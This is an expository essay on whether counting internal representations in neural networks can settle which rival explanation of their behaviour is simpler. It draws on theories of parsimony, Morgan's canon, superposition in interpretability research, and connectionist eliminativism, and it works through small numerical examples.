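# Counting Representations in Neural Networks as a Test of Which Explanation Is Simpler

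## Why anyone would count representations

Counting representations is a proposed way to choose between rival explanations of what an artificial neural network does. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the network uses on that basis. The proposal applies Ockham's razor, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* gives in its standard form as "entities are not to be multiplied beyond necessity". By this principle, if two explanations fit the same behaviour, the one that posits fewer representations is preferable.

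Suppose a language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, always continues "The keys" with "are" and "The key" with "is". The subject explanation is that the model represents which noun is the subject and whether that noun is singular or plural. The nearest-noun explanation is that it represents only whether the latest noun is singular or plural, and uses that to choose the verb. Both explanations fit every sentence in which the subject comes right before the verb. The nearest-noun explanation needs one representation instead of two, so Occam's razor seems to favour it.

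The phrase "The keys to the cabinet" separates the two explanations because its subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how researchers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to "are" and "is" after such a phrase, and they report a large body of evidence that the predictions of modern models follow the structure of the sentence. So the leaner explanation, that the model matches the verb to the nearest noun, was wrong, at least for these models. Counting representations would have been worth trying only before anyone ran the test, and the count would have favoured the wrong explanation. One case proves little, but it shows that people want a count to help them choose between explanations when the behaviour seen so far fits both.

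The same argument appears in debates about whether language models have minds. As Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it in *Deflating Deflationism*, a critic says that training on a vast body of text already explains what the model writes, so there is no need to posit beliefs or understanding as well. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that parsimony decides between two explanations only when all else is equal, and often it isn't. The description "it multiplies matrices" is consistent with any output, so it doesn't predict any particular one, but the claim that a model can track other people's beliefs predicts success on a whole family of tasks.

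Counting also has a place in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains the behaviour of networks through their internal representations and computations, because rival explanations of a single network are a practical problem there. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. They propose parsimony as one standard for such cases, and define it as the number of entities an explanation posits, with fewer being better. They add in a footnote that it is not always clear what counts as an entity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies a similar standard to its own method for decomposing networks, which is meant to use as few components as possible to replicate what the network does on its training data.

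### Morgan's canon

The best-known rule for modest explanations of minds comes from the study of animals. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), C. Lloyd Morgan set out the rule psychologists call Morgan's canon, which says that we must not attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" can explain it. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, gives the example of a dog that learns to open a latched gate with its nose. The dog might have learned this by trial and error, making a movement that happened to open the gate and coming to associate the two. Morgan's contemporaries were quick to credit such a dog with reason, perhaps with an understanding of how latches work.

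The canon ranks faculties without giving a number, and its ranking can favour the less simple explanation. Morgan agreed that it often seems simpler to say an animal reasons than to trace its behaviour to the complex results of practical experience. But he answered that the simplicity of an explanation is "no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden rift in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation for the canyon of the Colorado than long ages of wear by a stream, yet scientists accept that the stream formed it. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, therefore calls it a misrepresentation to read the canon as a rule of parsimony. Most people now read it that way, according to the entry on Morgan's canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

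Morgan based his ordering of mental faculties on evolution. He assumed that mental complexity rises with the complexity of the organism and has so far reached its maximum in humans. An animal may therefore not have evolved some higher faculty, and an observer needs good reasons before assuming that it has. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, identify two premises behind this reasoning: any organism with a higher faculty also has a lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. If both are true, a higher faculty that adds nothing to what the lower one already achieves would not have evolved. Morgan's canon still allows an observer to explain a particular act by a higher process when independent evidence shows that the animal has that process.

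Scholars disagree about what Morgan's canon requires when a lower explanation is available. According to the entry on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Morgan told psychologists to deny that the higher faculty is present. Fitzpatrick finds him wavering between denial and suspending judgement, and thinks denial is hard to defend. If the evidence does not favour either explanation, one can stay neutral, and attributing too little to an animal is as much an error as attributing too much. Anyone who finds that one explanation of a network posits fewer representations has the same choice. They might accept that explanation, or they might only hold off from accepting the one that posits more, which needs much less support from the count.

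Starzak (2017), in *Interpretations without justification*, points out that Morgan's canon needs a clear sense in which one process is higher or lower than another. Morgan's own sense doesn't apply to a neural network, which has a training history but no place in a series of evolving organisms, and which did not pass through the stages psychologists use to order children's abilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists several things that "lower" has come to mean for animals: fewer cognitive processes, fewer evolutionary changes in the ancestors, or a position near the bottom of a hierarchy that starts with associative learning. A network has no ancestors, so there are no evolutionary changes to count. The hierarchy is supported partly by the fact that associative learning is widespread among animals, and it is unclear why that should carry over to software. Counting what an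 explanation posits is appealing largely because it seems to need no history at all, and for a network the natural things to count are representations.

### What a network holds

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer's neurons output for one input. A layer of three neurons might give (0.2, 0, 1.7) for one sentence and (0, 0.9, 0.4) for another. Each vector is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron in the layer.

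Engineers often call any such pattern a representation. Philosophers ask for more, and Millière and Buckner set out two conditions on which theories of representation have largely converged. The state must carry information about the thing it stands for, and the system must use that information. They use grammatical number to show how to test both conditions. A researcher first trains a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activation vector whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vector carries that information. The researcher then erases the information, changing as little else as possible, and checks whether the model still makes verbs agree with their subjects. If agreement breaks down, the model was using the information. A state that passes both tests might still be only a link in a causal chain, so Millière and Buckner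 add that a representation must be able to be wrong. This requires an account of what the state is supposed to track, which usually appeals to the process that selected the state. For a network, that process is training.

In this example the pattern of activation is the vehicle, the physical or mathematical state that does the representing. "The subject is plural" is the content, or what the vehicle represents. The distinction affects the count because a model might represent the same content with one pattern at an early layer and a different pattern at a later one. That is one content and two vehicles, so an explanation that looks simple when we count contents may look less simple when we count vehicles.

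Interpretability researchers speak more often of features than of representations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the plural in a sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats features as the fundamental units of representation, which cannot be broken down into simpler ones, but also calls the notion "central yet elusive". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to write a satisfactory definition and worked with three candidates.

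They are more definite about how a network stores features, and take each feature to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, and so on, then the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors a network uses to encode words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

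If a feature's direction lies along the axis of a single neuron, that neuron alone represents the feature. Elhage and colleagues observe that this seems to be rare in large language models. A direction such as (0.6, 0.8) involves two neurons, and both will also help represent other features. In a distributed representation, many neurons together represent a feature, and each of them also helps represent many others.

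### Three features in two neurons

Two neurons give a flat plane, and a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. It has room for three directions if they may lean on one another a little. Let the neurons' outputs take negative values, and place three features at equal angles around a circle:

- plural: (1, 0)
- past tense: (−0.5, 0.87)
- question: (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature back means multiplying each of the two numbers in the activation vector by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative sum with zero. The table gives the results for some inputs.

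| Features present, each at strength 1 | Activation vector | Plural reads | Past tense reads | Question reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| past tense | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| plural and past tense | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature comes back perfectly when it is active alone. When two are active together, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. This loss is called interference, and the arrangement is useful only if the features seldom occur together. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, with some interference as a result. A set of directions is overcomplete if it has more members than the space has dimensions, like the three here.

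Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements through training. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, despite the interference between them. They were cautious about how far these results from toy networks apply to real ones.

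Superposition makes the count ambiguous even in this small example. The vector (0.5, 0.87) from the third row is the sum of plural and past tense, each at strength 1. But the three directions add up to zero, so plural at 2, past tense at 2 and question at 1 give the same vector. An analyst who had never heard of these directions might propose a single feature that points along (0.5, 0.87), perhaps "plural subject in the past". The same vector can therefore count as two features, three or one. Always choosing the shortest list would mean using a single feature for every vector and adding a new direction for each, so the analyst has to decide which directions to allow before counting.

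Real networks do not come with a list of directions. Researchers commonly get one from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the resulting features are not the only possible decomposition of the network's activity.

### A program and a network

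This difficulty hardly arises with an ordinary computer program. A programmer implementing the nearest-noun explanation would write one variable, such as `latest_noun_number`. The subject explanation would need two, such as `subject` and `subject_number`. Anyone can open the two files and count the variables. A programmer could pack the subject and its number into one variable, but the code that unpacks them would show that it holds two values.

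A trained network has weights and activations but no labels for what they represent. Millière and Buckner contrast the discrete symbols of classical programs with the distributed patterns of neural networks, which have no built-in parts that each carry a separate meaning. In some places, even the individual numbers in the activation vector depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying an invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings and undoing it in the weights that follow changes every coordinate but leaves the model's behavior the same. An observer therefore couldn't use that behavior to determine which coordinates to count along.

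The proposal to rank explanations by counting their representations depends on the answers to two questions. Does a network contain a definite number of representations that better methods would reveal, or does the number depend partly on the method? And can the counts researchers are able to obtain rank rival explanations reliably, so that the same explanation uses fewer representations under every reasonable way of counting?

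## What parsimony asks us to count

Ontological parsimony is the preference for theories that posit fewer things. It can be qualitative, which means positing fewer kinds of thing, or quantitative, which means positing fewer individual things. Suppose a farmer finds tracks around her henhouse. If she blames two foxes instead of a fox and a badger, she posits fewer kinds of animal but the same number of animals. If she blames one fox instead of two, she posits fewer animals but the same number of kinds.

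The philosopher David Lewis judged parsimony by how many kinds of things a theory posits, not how many things. Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, quotes his 1973 statement that he recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony". Applying this view to a neural network requires deciding what counts as a kind. If all representations belong to a single kind, any two explanations that posit representations are equally parsimonious, however many they posit. If each content, such as "plural" or "past tense", is its own kind, then counting kinds amounts to counting contents, and a network that represented "plural" in forty places would have only one kind of representation. On Lewis's view, the nearest-noun explanation of verb agreement is therefore more parsimonious than the subject explanation only if contents are kinds.

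### One neutrino or seventeen million

Nolan argues that the number of individuals matters too, and he draws on two cases from the history of science. In the 1920s and 1930s, beta decay puzzled physicists because a radioactive nucleus emits an electron but loses more energy than the electron carries away. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that the nucleus also emits an undetected particle, and Enrico Fermi worked out the theory of this particle, the neutrino. Two undetected particles, each with half the missing energy, would have explained the observations just as well, and so would seventeen million, each with a tiny share. All these theories posit one new kind of particle, so qualitative parsimony can't separate them. Yet Pauli and Fermi almost always wrote as if there were just one neutrino per decay, and Nolan thinks they were right not to stay neutral about the number.

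His other case is Avogadro's hypothesis. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen combine to give two volumes of steam, where chemists might have expected one. Avogadro explained this by supposing that each oxygen molecule splits in half, and so must contain at least two atoms. Avogadro chose two, though four, six or eight atoms per molecule would also have fitted the measurements if hydrogen molecules had the same number.

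Nolan points out that in the seventeen-million theory every neutrino carries some of the missing energy, and removing any one would leave the total short. A rule against entities that contribute nothing therefore doesn't exclude that theory. The same goes for representations. A researcher might erase each representation that an explanation posits, one at a time, and find that the network's behaviour changes every time. That would show that they all contribute to the behaviour, but a rival explanation might still account for it with fewer.

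Nolan also argues for counting within each kind instead of adding everything up. Someone who believes that numbers exist is already committed to infinitely many things, so adding one neutrino or seventeen million gives the same total. Even in a finite total, thirty extra things matter much less to someone who already accepts billions than to someone who accepts one. A large language model has billions of weights, so a few more representations would barely change a total that included the weights. So we have to compare the number of representations in one explanation with the number in the other.

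### Why fewer might be better

Nolan doesn't explain why a smaller number should be a mark of a better theory. Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, argues that a smaller number helps to explain more in what he calls additive cases, where identical objects each contribute a share and the shares add up to the effect. His example is beta decay, which seemed to lose half a unit of spin, a property of particles that comes in fixed amounts. One neutrino with spin 1/2 would account for the loss, and so would ten neutrinos with spin 1/20 each. But if particles with spin 1/20 existed, we might expect some experiment to have shown a loss of 1/20, or of 9/20 if nine escaped together, and none had. Someone who posits one neutrino can explain this by saying that no particles have such small spins, while someone who posits ten needs an extra law, for instance that neutrinos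 always come in tens.

Baker notes two limits to this argument. Energy, unlike spin, can take any value in a range, so if only energy had been missing, there would perhaps have been no reason to prefer one neutrino to several. The preference also weakens if physicists already accept both sorts of particle for other reasons, because explaining beta decay by one sort doesn't remove the other from their theory. This second limit matters for networks. Suppose other experiments have already shown that a model represents both which noun is the subject and whether it is plural. Researchers then believe the model contains the same representations whether they explain verb agreement with one of them or both.

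Representations are mostly not additive in Baker's sense. "Which noun is the subject" and "that noun is plural" do different jobs, and the model can't get the verb right by adding them up like parts of a single quantity. Baker sets aside the case of unseen planets that disturb a known planet's orbit, because planets differ in mass and their pulls can cancel. Features in superposition can also cancel, as the three features in the two-neuron layer did.

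Jansson and Tallant, in *Quantitative Parsimony*, therefore look for a defence that covers more cases. They start from the fact that two claims together can't be more probable than either of them alone. Let H₁ be the hypothesis of one neutrino with spin 1/2 and H₂ the hypothesis of two with spin 1/4, and suppose that nothing physicists already know makes H₂ more probable than H₁. H₁ fits the evidence as it stands. H₂ needs a further claim, L, to explain why nobody has seen one of these neutrinos on its own. L might be a law that they only ever appear in pairs. The probability of the whole package is

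P(H₂ and L) = P(H₂) × P(L given H₂).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H₁ and H₂ each have probability 0.3. If L has probability 0.2 given H₂, then H₂ and L together have probability 0.06, a fifth of H₁'s. If physicists had strong independent grounds for L and gave it 0.95 instead, the two together would have probability 0.285, and the preference for one neutrino would almost disappear. Jansson and Tallant count it as a merit of their account that the size of the preference depends on how improbable the extra claim is.

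Jansson and Tallant treat Avogadro's case similarly. Suppose water contains twice as much hydrogen as oxygen. If the molecules of both gases have two atoms each, two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen could produce two volumes of H₂O or one of H₄O₂. If the molecules have four atoms each, the gases could produce four volumes of H₂O, two of H₄O₂ or one of H₈O₄. Chemists observed two volumes. If the possible results are equally likely under each hypothesis, that observation had a probability of 1/2 on the two-atom hypothesis and 1/3 on the four-atom one, so it favours the two-atom hypothesis by three to two. The weak point is the assumption that the results are equally likely, which they defend only as plausible given what chemists knew at the time.

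Their account also covers the discovery of Neptune. Before astronomers found it, they knew that one unseen planet or several could explain Uranus's irregular motion. But two planets would produce the same disturbance as one only if their masses and orbits happened to be coordinated, and that coordination is an extra claim.

Jansson and Tallant limit their principle to rival explanations of the same thing against the same background knowledge. To show why, they imagine that physicists agree the universe will end in a collapse. A rule to posit as few neutrinos as possible overall would then favour an early collapse, because fewer atoms would have time to decay and produce neutrinos. Nobody would take that as evidence about when the universe will end. For a network, this means comparing how many representations each explanation uses to account for a particular behaviour, not how many the network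 has altogether.

Their defence also justifies preferring the shorter list only in cases where the longer one needs an extra assumption and doesn't start out as more probable. With verb agreement, it's doubtful that the subject explanation starts out as less probable than the nearest-noun explanation. The model learns from text in which verbs agree with their subjects, so training rewards it for tracking the subject. Someone who knew this might reasonably have considered the longer list more probable before anyone tested the model on "The keys to the cabinet".

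### Are representations free?

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer proposes counting only fundamental entities, which don't depend on anything else for their existence. A table, for example, is derivative because it depends on its parts. Schaffer calls the familiar rule the Razor and his replacement the Laser. Under the Laser, we shouldn't multiply fundamental entities without necessity, but derivative ones don't count against a theory.

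Baron and Tallant quote his main example in *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*. Esther has a successful theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that all of Esther's particles are made of various combinations of 10 types of string. Feng's theory seems clearly better, yet it posits 110 types of thing, while Esther's posits 100. If only fundamental types count, Feng's theory is simpler, with 10 types to Esther's 100.

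Under the Laser, representations seem not to count because they aren't fundamental. They depend on neurons and weights, and once the weights and the input are fixed, every activation follows. The weights in turn depend on the hardware that stores them, which makes representations even less fundamental. Two researchers who explain the same network by different representations agree about everything those representations depend on, so their explanations would always tie under the Laser. The Laser would also undercut the critic in an argument that Grzankowski and colleagues reconstruct, who thinks it extravagant to posit beliefs in addition to what training has produced. If the beliefs depend on the trained weights, positing them doesn't make a theory less parsimonious.

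Baron and Tallant reply that Esther's and Feng's theories differ in more than their number of entities. Feng's is also deeper and more unified, and those merits can outweigh a larger number of entities. They then give a case that seems to count against the Laser. Charlie's theory has 10 types of string that make up 100 types of particle. Zibeon's explains the same things with 10 types of string and only 20 types of particle. Zibeon's theory seems better, although both have the same number of fundamental types. Defenders of the Laser can answer that Zibeon's theory is more unified. Baron and Tallant accept this and conclude that neither case decides between the two rules.

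They find better evidence in scientific practice. In the 1950s, biologists had two explanations for why areas separated by natural barriers have different species. One appealed to migration and natural selection. The other, proposed by Léon Croizat, also included the movement of tectonic plates. Critics objected that the plates were a new and unsupported kind of entity, even though tectonic plates aren't fundamental. Avogadro's atoms aren't fundamental either, and their number still seems to matter. These cases show that scientists count derivative things. They are weaker evidence that scientists should, because later evidence established Croizat's theory over the more parsimonious one.

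The argument from probability is a better reason to count representations. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *The Razor and the Laser*, distinguish what a theory is committed to from what counts against its simplicity, and describe derivative entities under the Laser as commitments that don't count against it. But such a commitment can still be mistaken. A researcher who has a network's weights still doesn't know which representations they give rise to. Each representation she says the network has, such as "plural" or "past tense", is another claim that may be wrong. She therefore has a reason to keep her list short even if Schaffer is right about how to measure the simplicity of the world.

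Saenz, in *Measuring Ontological Simplicity*, suggests a third option: counting only things that are independent of one another. Two things are independent if neither depends, even partly, on the other and they don't both depend on something else. A theory's score is the size of the largest group of mutually independent things it contains. In the layer with two neurons and three features, each feature depends on both neurons, so no feature is independent of another feature or of either neuron. If the neurons are independent of each other, they form the largest group, and the score is two. The score would still be two if the layer stored a hundred features. More generally, if an explanation includes the neurons and everything else in it depends on them, the score equals the number of neurons. Like Schaffer's rule, this one gives all such explanations of the same network the same result.

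### Conditions on a count

Before a count of representations can favour one explanation over another, it has to meet four conditions.

To count items, we need a rule for telling one from two. Avogadro's hypothesis is about atoms, and it's clear enough what it would mean for a molecule to contain one more atom. Properties are harder to count. Baker asks whether a 2002 kg object would have a new kind of property if we had weighed many 2 kg objects but never a 2002 kg one. The same question arises for a network's features, even in a layer of two neurons.

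Researchers must count the same unit in both explanations. One content can have many vehicles, so a researcher who counts contents in her own explanation and vehicles in her rival's will easily make her own look simpler, whether or not it is. Both explanations must also divide their items equally finely. One may list "plural" as a single item where the other lists regular plurals, irregular plurals and pairs of nouns joined by "and", though both describe the same thing in the network.

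The items must be separately posited, meaning that each could be absent while the others are present. This follows from the argument about probability, because if A guarantees B, then A and B together are exactly as probable as A alone. For example, someone who says that a model represents a subject as plural and also as not singular has probably made only one claim.

Both explanations must also fit the evidence equally well. The nearest-noun explanation failed this requirement, and its shorter list didn't make up for that. Fit includes how much an explanation predicts. An explanation with just one representation, "the correct verb form", would be very short, but it wouldn't show how the model finds the correct form or predict which sentences the model will get wrong.

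Even when all four conditions are met, we don't know how heavily to weigh a smaller count against a theory's other merits, a question Nolan deliberately leaves open.

### Fewer states or fewer links

The four conditions also don't establish whether representations are the right things to count. Psychologists who study animals have faced this problem with intervening variables, the internal states they propose between what happens to an animal and what it does.

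A researcher can deprive a rat of water, feed it dry food or inject it with salt, and then measure how much it drinks, how often it presses a lever for water and how bitter a drink it will accept. If each treatment affects each measurement, a theory without internal states needs a separate link for each pair, or 3 × 3 = 9 links. A theory that includes thirst as an internal state needs three links from the treatments to thirst and three from thirst to the measurements, or 6 in total. The second theory has one more internal state and three fewer links.

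In general, m inputs and n outputs need m × n direct links, or m + n links through a single state.

| Inputs | Outputs | Direct links | Links through one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

With one input and one output, the added state makes the explanation more complex without removing any links. With two of each, the number of links is the same with or without the state. With three or more of each, the state reduces the number of links, and the reduction grows quickly as inputs and outputs are added.

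The same arithmetic applies to a language model. The word "these", the word "many" and the ending "-s" can each indicate a plural subject, in which case the model must predict "are" rather than "is", "they" rather than "it" and "themselves" rather than "itself". An explanation without a representation of "plural" needs nine links, one from each cue to each prediction, while an explanation with that representation needs six, three from the cues to it and three from it to the predictions. Counting representations favours the explanation with nine links, and counting links favours the explanation with six. Both counts can satisfy all four conditions, since each applies the same unit to both explanations.

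The theory with thirst also rules out more. Suppose, for simplicity, that a treatment's effect on a measurement is its effect on thirst multiplied by thirst's effect on that measurement. If dry food makes a rat twice as thirsty as salt does, it must then have twice the effect of salt on drinking, lever pressing and tolerance for bitterness. The theory with nine separate links allows any pattern of effects. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that a theory that allows fewer patterns gains more support when one of its patterns turns up. Baron and Tallant illustrate his argument with dice. If someone rolls a three, a four-sided die is a better guess than a six-sided one, because the three had a probability of 1/4 on the first and 1/6 on the second. Likewise, if the rat's behaviour shows the fixed proportions, that evidence favours the theory with thirst, even though it has an extra internal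 state. The usual formal penalties for complexity apply to adjustable parameters, such as the strengths of links, so they would also tend to favour the theory with thirst.

Both sides in the long dispute over whether chimpanzees read minds have appealed to parsimony for this reason. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews 2016) describes experiments in which Hare, Call and Tomasello let a subordinate chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The subordinate avoided food that the dominant could see and went for food that was hidden from it. On the mindreading hypothesis, the subordinate observes the dominant's behaviour, forms a belief about what the dominant sees, and acts on that belief. On the behaviour-reading hypothesis, the subordinate acts directly on what it observes, using learned regularities, such as that a dominant facing the food will take it.

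Povinelli and Vonk judge parsimony by the number of internal states. They argue that a mindreader has to read behaviour anyway, so the belief about the other animal's mind is an unnecessary addition. The philosopher Elliott Sober describes this as snipping an intervening variable. Defenders of mindreading, including Whiten, count rules instead, and answer that a single grasp of what others can see unifies many behaviours that would otherwise each need a separate rule.

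Sober's solution is to look for evidence that the intervening variable exists, as he had already done in *Black box inference* (1998). He suggests giving chimpanzees two tasks. In one, an animal can steal food through a clear or an opaque tunnel; in the other, through a noisy or a quiet trapdoor. Chimpanzees tested on these tasks separately had overwhelmingly chosen the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. If a single state, such as a belief about what the competitor will notice, causes both choices, then an animal that passes one task should be more likely to pass the other. If the animal has merely learned two separate associations, then once we know which tunnels and trapdoors it faced, passing one task should not make it any more likely to pass the other.

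Andrews doubts that this would separate the two hypotheses. A behaviour-reader might also have a unifying concept, such as detection, that doesn't involve minds. Litmus paper, for example, detects acid. A chimpanzee could learn that it gets food when it goes undetected, whether because it was behind a rock or because it held back its food call. It would then pass or fail the two tasks together, just as a mindreader would. A correlation would be good evidence that one state causes both choices, but it wouldn't show whether that state represents what the competitor notices or only what the competitor detects. An experiment on a language model could leave a similar question open. It might show that all three cues to a plural subject act through a single state, which would settle the number of links, but researchers would still have to find out whether that state represents a plural subject or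 merely the presence of several things.

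## Whether a distributed network contains separate representations

All the ways of counting described so far assume that a network contains separate representations. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some connectionist models contain none, or at least none that match individual beliefs. Connectionist models are neural networks that researchers offer as models of the mind. The paper argues that if human memory works like one sort of connectionist network, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things release, doesn't exist. It takes no side on whether human memory does work that way.

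### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

The argument starts from the everyday view that a belief has a content, helps to cause other beliefs and actions, and is functionally discrete, meaning that it can come, go or act without other beliefs doing so. Ramsey and colleagues call these claims together propositional modularity. Henry, for example, can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one he used.

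Older models of memory contain separate representations. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the rest, or check which nodes a search activated.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs coded the animal and the last eight coded the attribute, so the input for "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Training adjusted the weights and the biases, which are constants that units add to their summed inputs, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

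If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights and 5 biases, or 73 numbers. None of them is specific to "Dogs have fur", since each helps the network judge many propositions. Each judgement also depends on many of the numbers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped to cause an answer.

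Network B learned the same sixteen propositions as Network A, plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, that proposition would require only one new node and its links. The differences between A and B were widespread, however, and no part of B encoded only the new proposition. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same propositions can also end up with very different weights. A fairer test would compare Network B with several networks trained on A's propositions, each from different random weights.

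Ramsey and colleagues also conclude from such differences that connectionist theory gives no reason to treat all the networks that store "Dogs have fur" as a kind. Countless networks could store it, they argue, but a description of their weights would reveal nothing they all share. That is a problem for anyone who follows Lewis in counting kinds and takes each content to be a kind of representation.

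Even the number of contents in Network A is unclear. Its training examples covered sixteen of the 21 propositions that can be formed from three animals and seven attributes. Ramsey and colleagues tested it on two of the other five, and it correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. If a correct answer is enough to show that the network represents a proposition, it represents at least eighteen. Counting the animals and attributes separately would give ten contents instead.

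### One vehicle with many contents

Representations can still be counted when their parts are scattered. A word processor may store parts of one sentence at distant memory addresses, making the sentence hard to recognise, but someone who knew the system could erase it and leave the others untouched. Ramsey and colleagues discuss this case as an objection to their argument. Network A differs from the word processor because it uses the same weights to encode many propositions.

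Van Gelder's *Distributed Representation* defines distribution by this sharing. A representation counts as distributed if it is superposed, so that a single point in the space of possible representations stands for many contents at once. For stored knowledge, that point can be the network's full list of weights. In feedforward networks, where signals travel only from input to output, one set of weights normally represents many associations, according to *Distributed vs. local representation*. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes van Gelder's claim that superposition covers virtually all the standard cases of distribution, but adds that it doesn't separate every connectionist representation from every classical one, since some connectionist models represent a concept as a collection of features.

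Van Gelder's sense of superposition is wider than the one Elhage and colleagues use, which requires a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions. In a layer of two neurons, two features at right angles can each use both neurons, so one activation vector carries both contents. This is superposition in van Gelder's sense but not in the narrower one, because the layer has as many dimensions as features.

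On this definition, Network A has one vehicle, the list of 73 numbers, and at least sixteen contents. Network B also has one vehicle, as does any network whose full set of weights we treat as a single point, so counting vehicles this way gives all explanations of a network the same score. Counting contents can give different scores, but those scores depend on which contents the researcher lists.

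A network with two weights and one output illustrates superposed storage. It multiplies each of two input numbers by the corresponding weight and adds the products. An output of 1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means no answer. The input for "Dogs have fur" is (0.6, 0.8), and the input for "Cats have gills" is (−0.8, 0.6). Storing a proposition means multiplying its input by the output it should produce and adding the result to the weights.

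| Stored propositions | Weights | Output for "Dogs have fur" | Output for "Cats have gills" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs have fur" is true | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| "Cats have gills" is false | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −1 |
| both | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, both weights contribute to both answers, but subtracting (0.8, −0.6) removes what the network has stored about cats and leaves its answer about dogs at exactly 1. The two stored items also act separately, because the one about cats adds 0 to the answer about dogs. The weights alone don't determine this division, because (1.4, 0.2) is also the sum of (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.2). Only someone who knows how the inputs encode the propositions has a reason to split it as the table does.

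### Separate roles for shared weights

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that many networks have no separate part for each proposition, but argues that the representation of a proposition can be spread over many weights and still be a cause. She compares such a representation to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a discrete thing with a distinct effect, although its chemical structure may have no discrete role in biochemistry. In the same way, a belief could be discrete in psychology without being discrete in the network.

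Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenge a principle they think the argument relies on, which is that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Egan describes their counterexample as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. The two-weight network above is also a counterexample, since the item about cats has no effect on the answer about dogs.

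A defender of Ramsey and colleagues can answer that each item in the two-weight network has its own direction in the space of weights, and so isn't distributed in the relevant sense. Stored propositions are also harder to separate in Network A, because its hidden units apply a nonlinear function to their summed inputs. The propositions' effects therefore don't simply add up, and nobody can remove one proposition by subtracting a known list of numbers. Examples like the two-weight network show that shared weights can have separate roles, but not that the weights of Network A do.

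The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test that doesn't require separate parts. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* describes the test as counting a belief as a cause of an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich replies that the test fails when another belief would have had the same effect. Suppose Clouseau inferred that the butler was lying from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly rule out his belief about the train as a cause.

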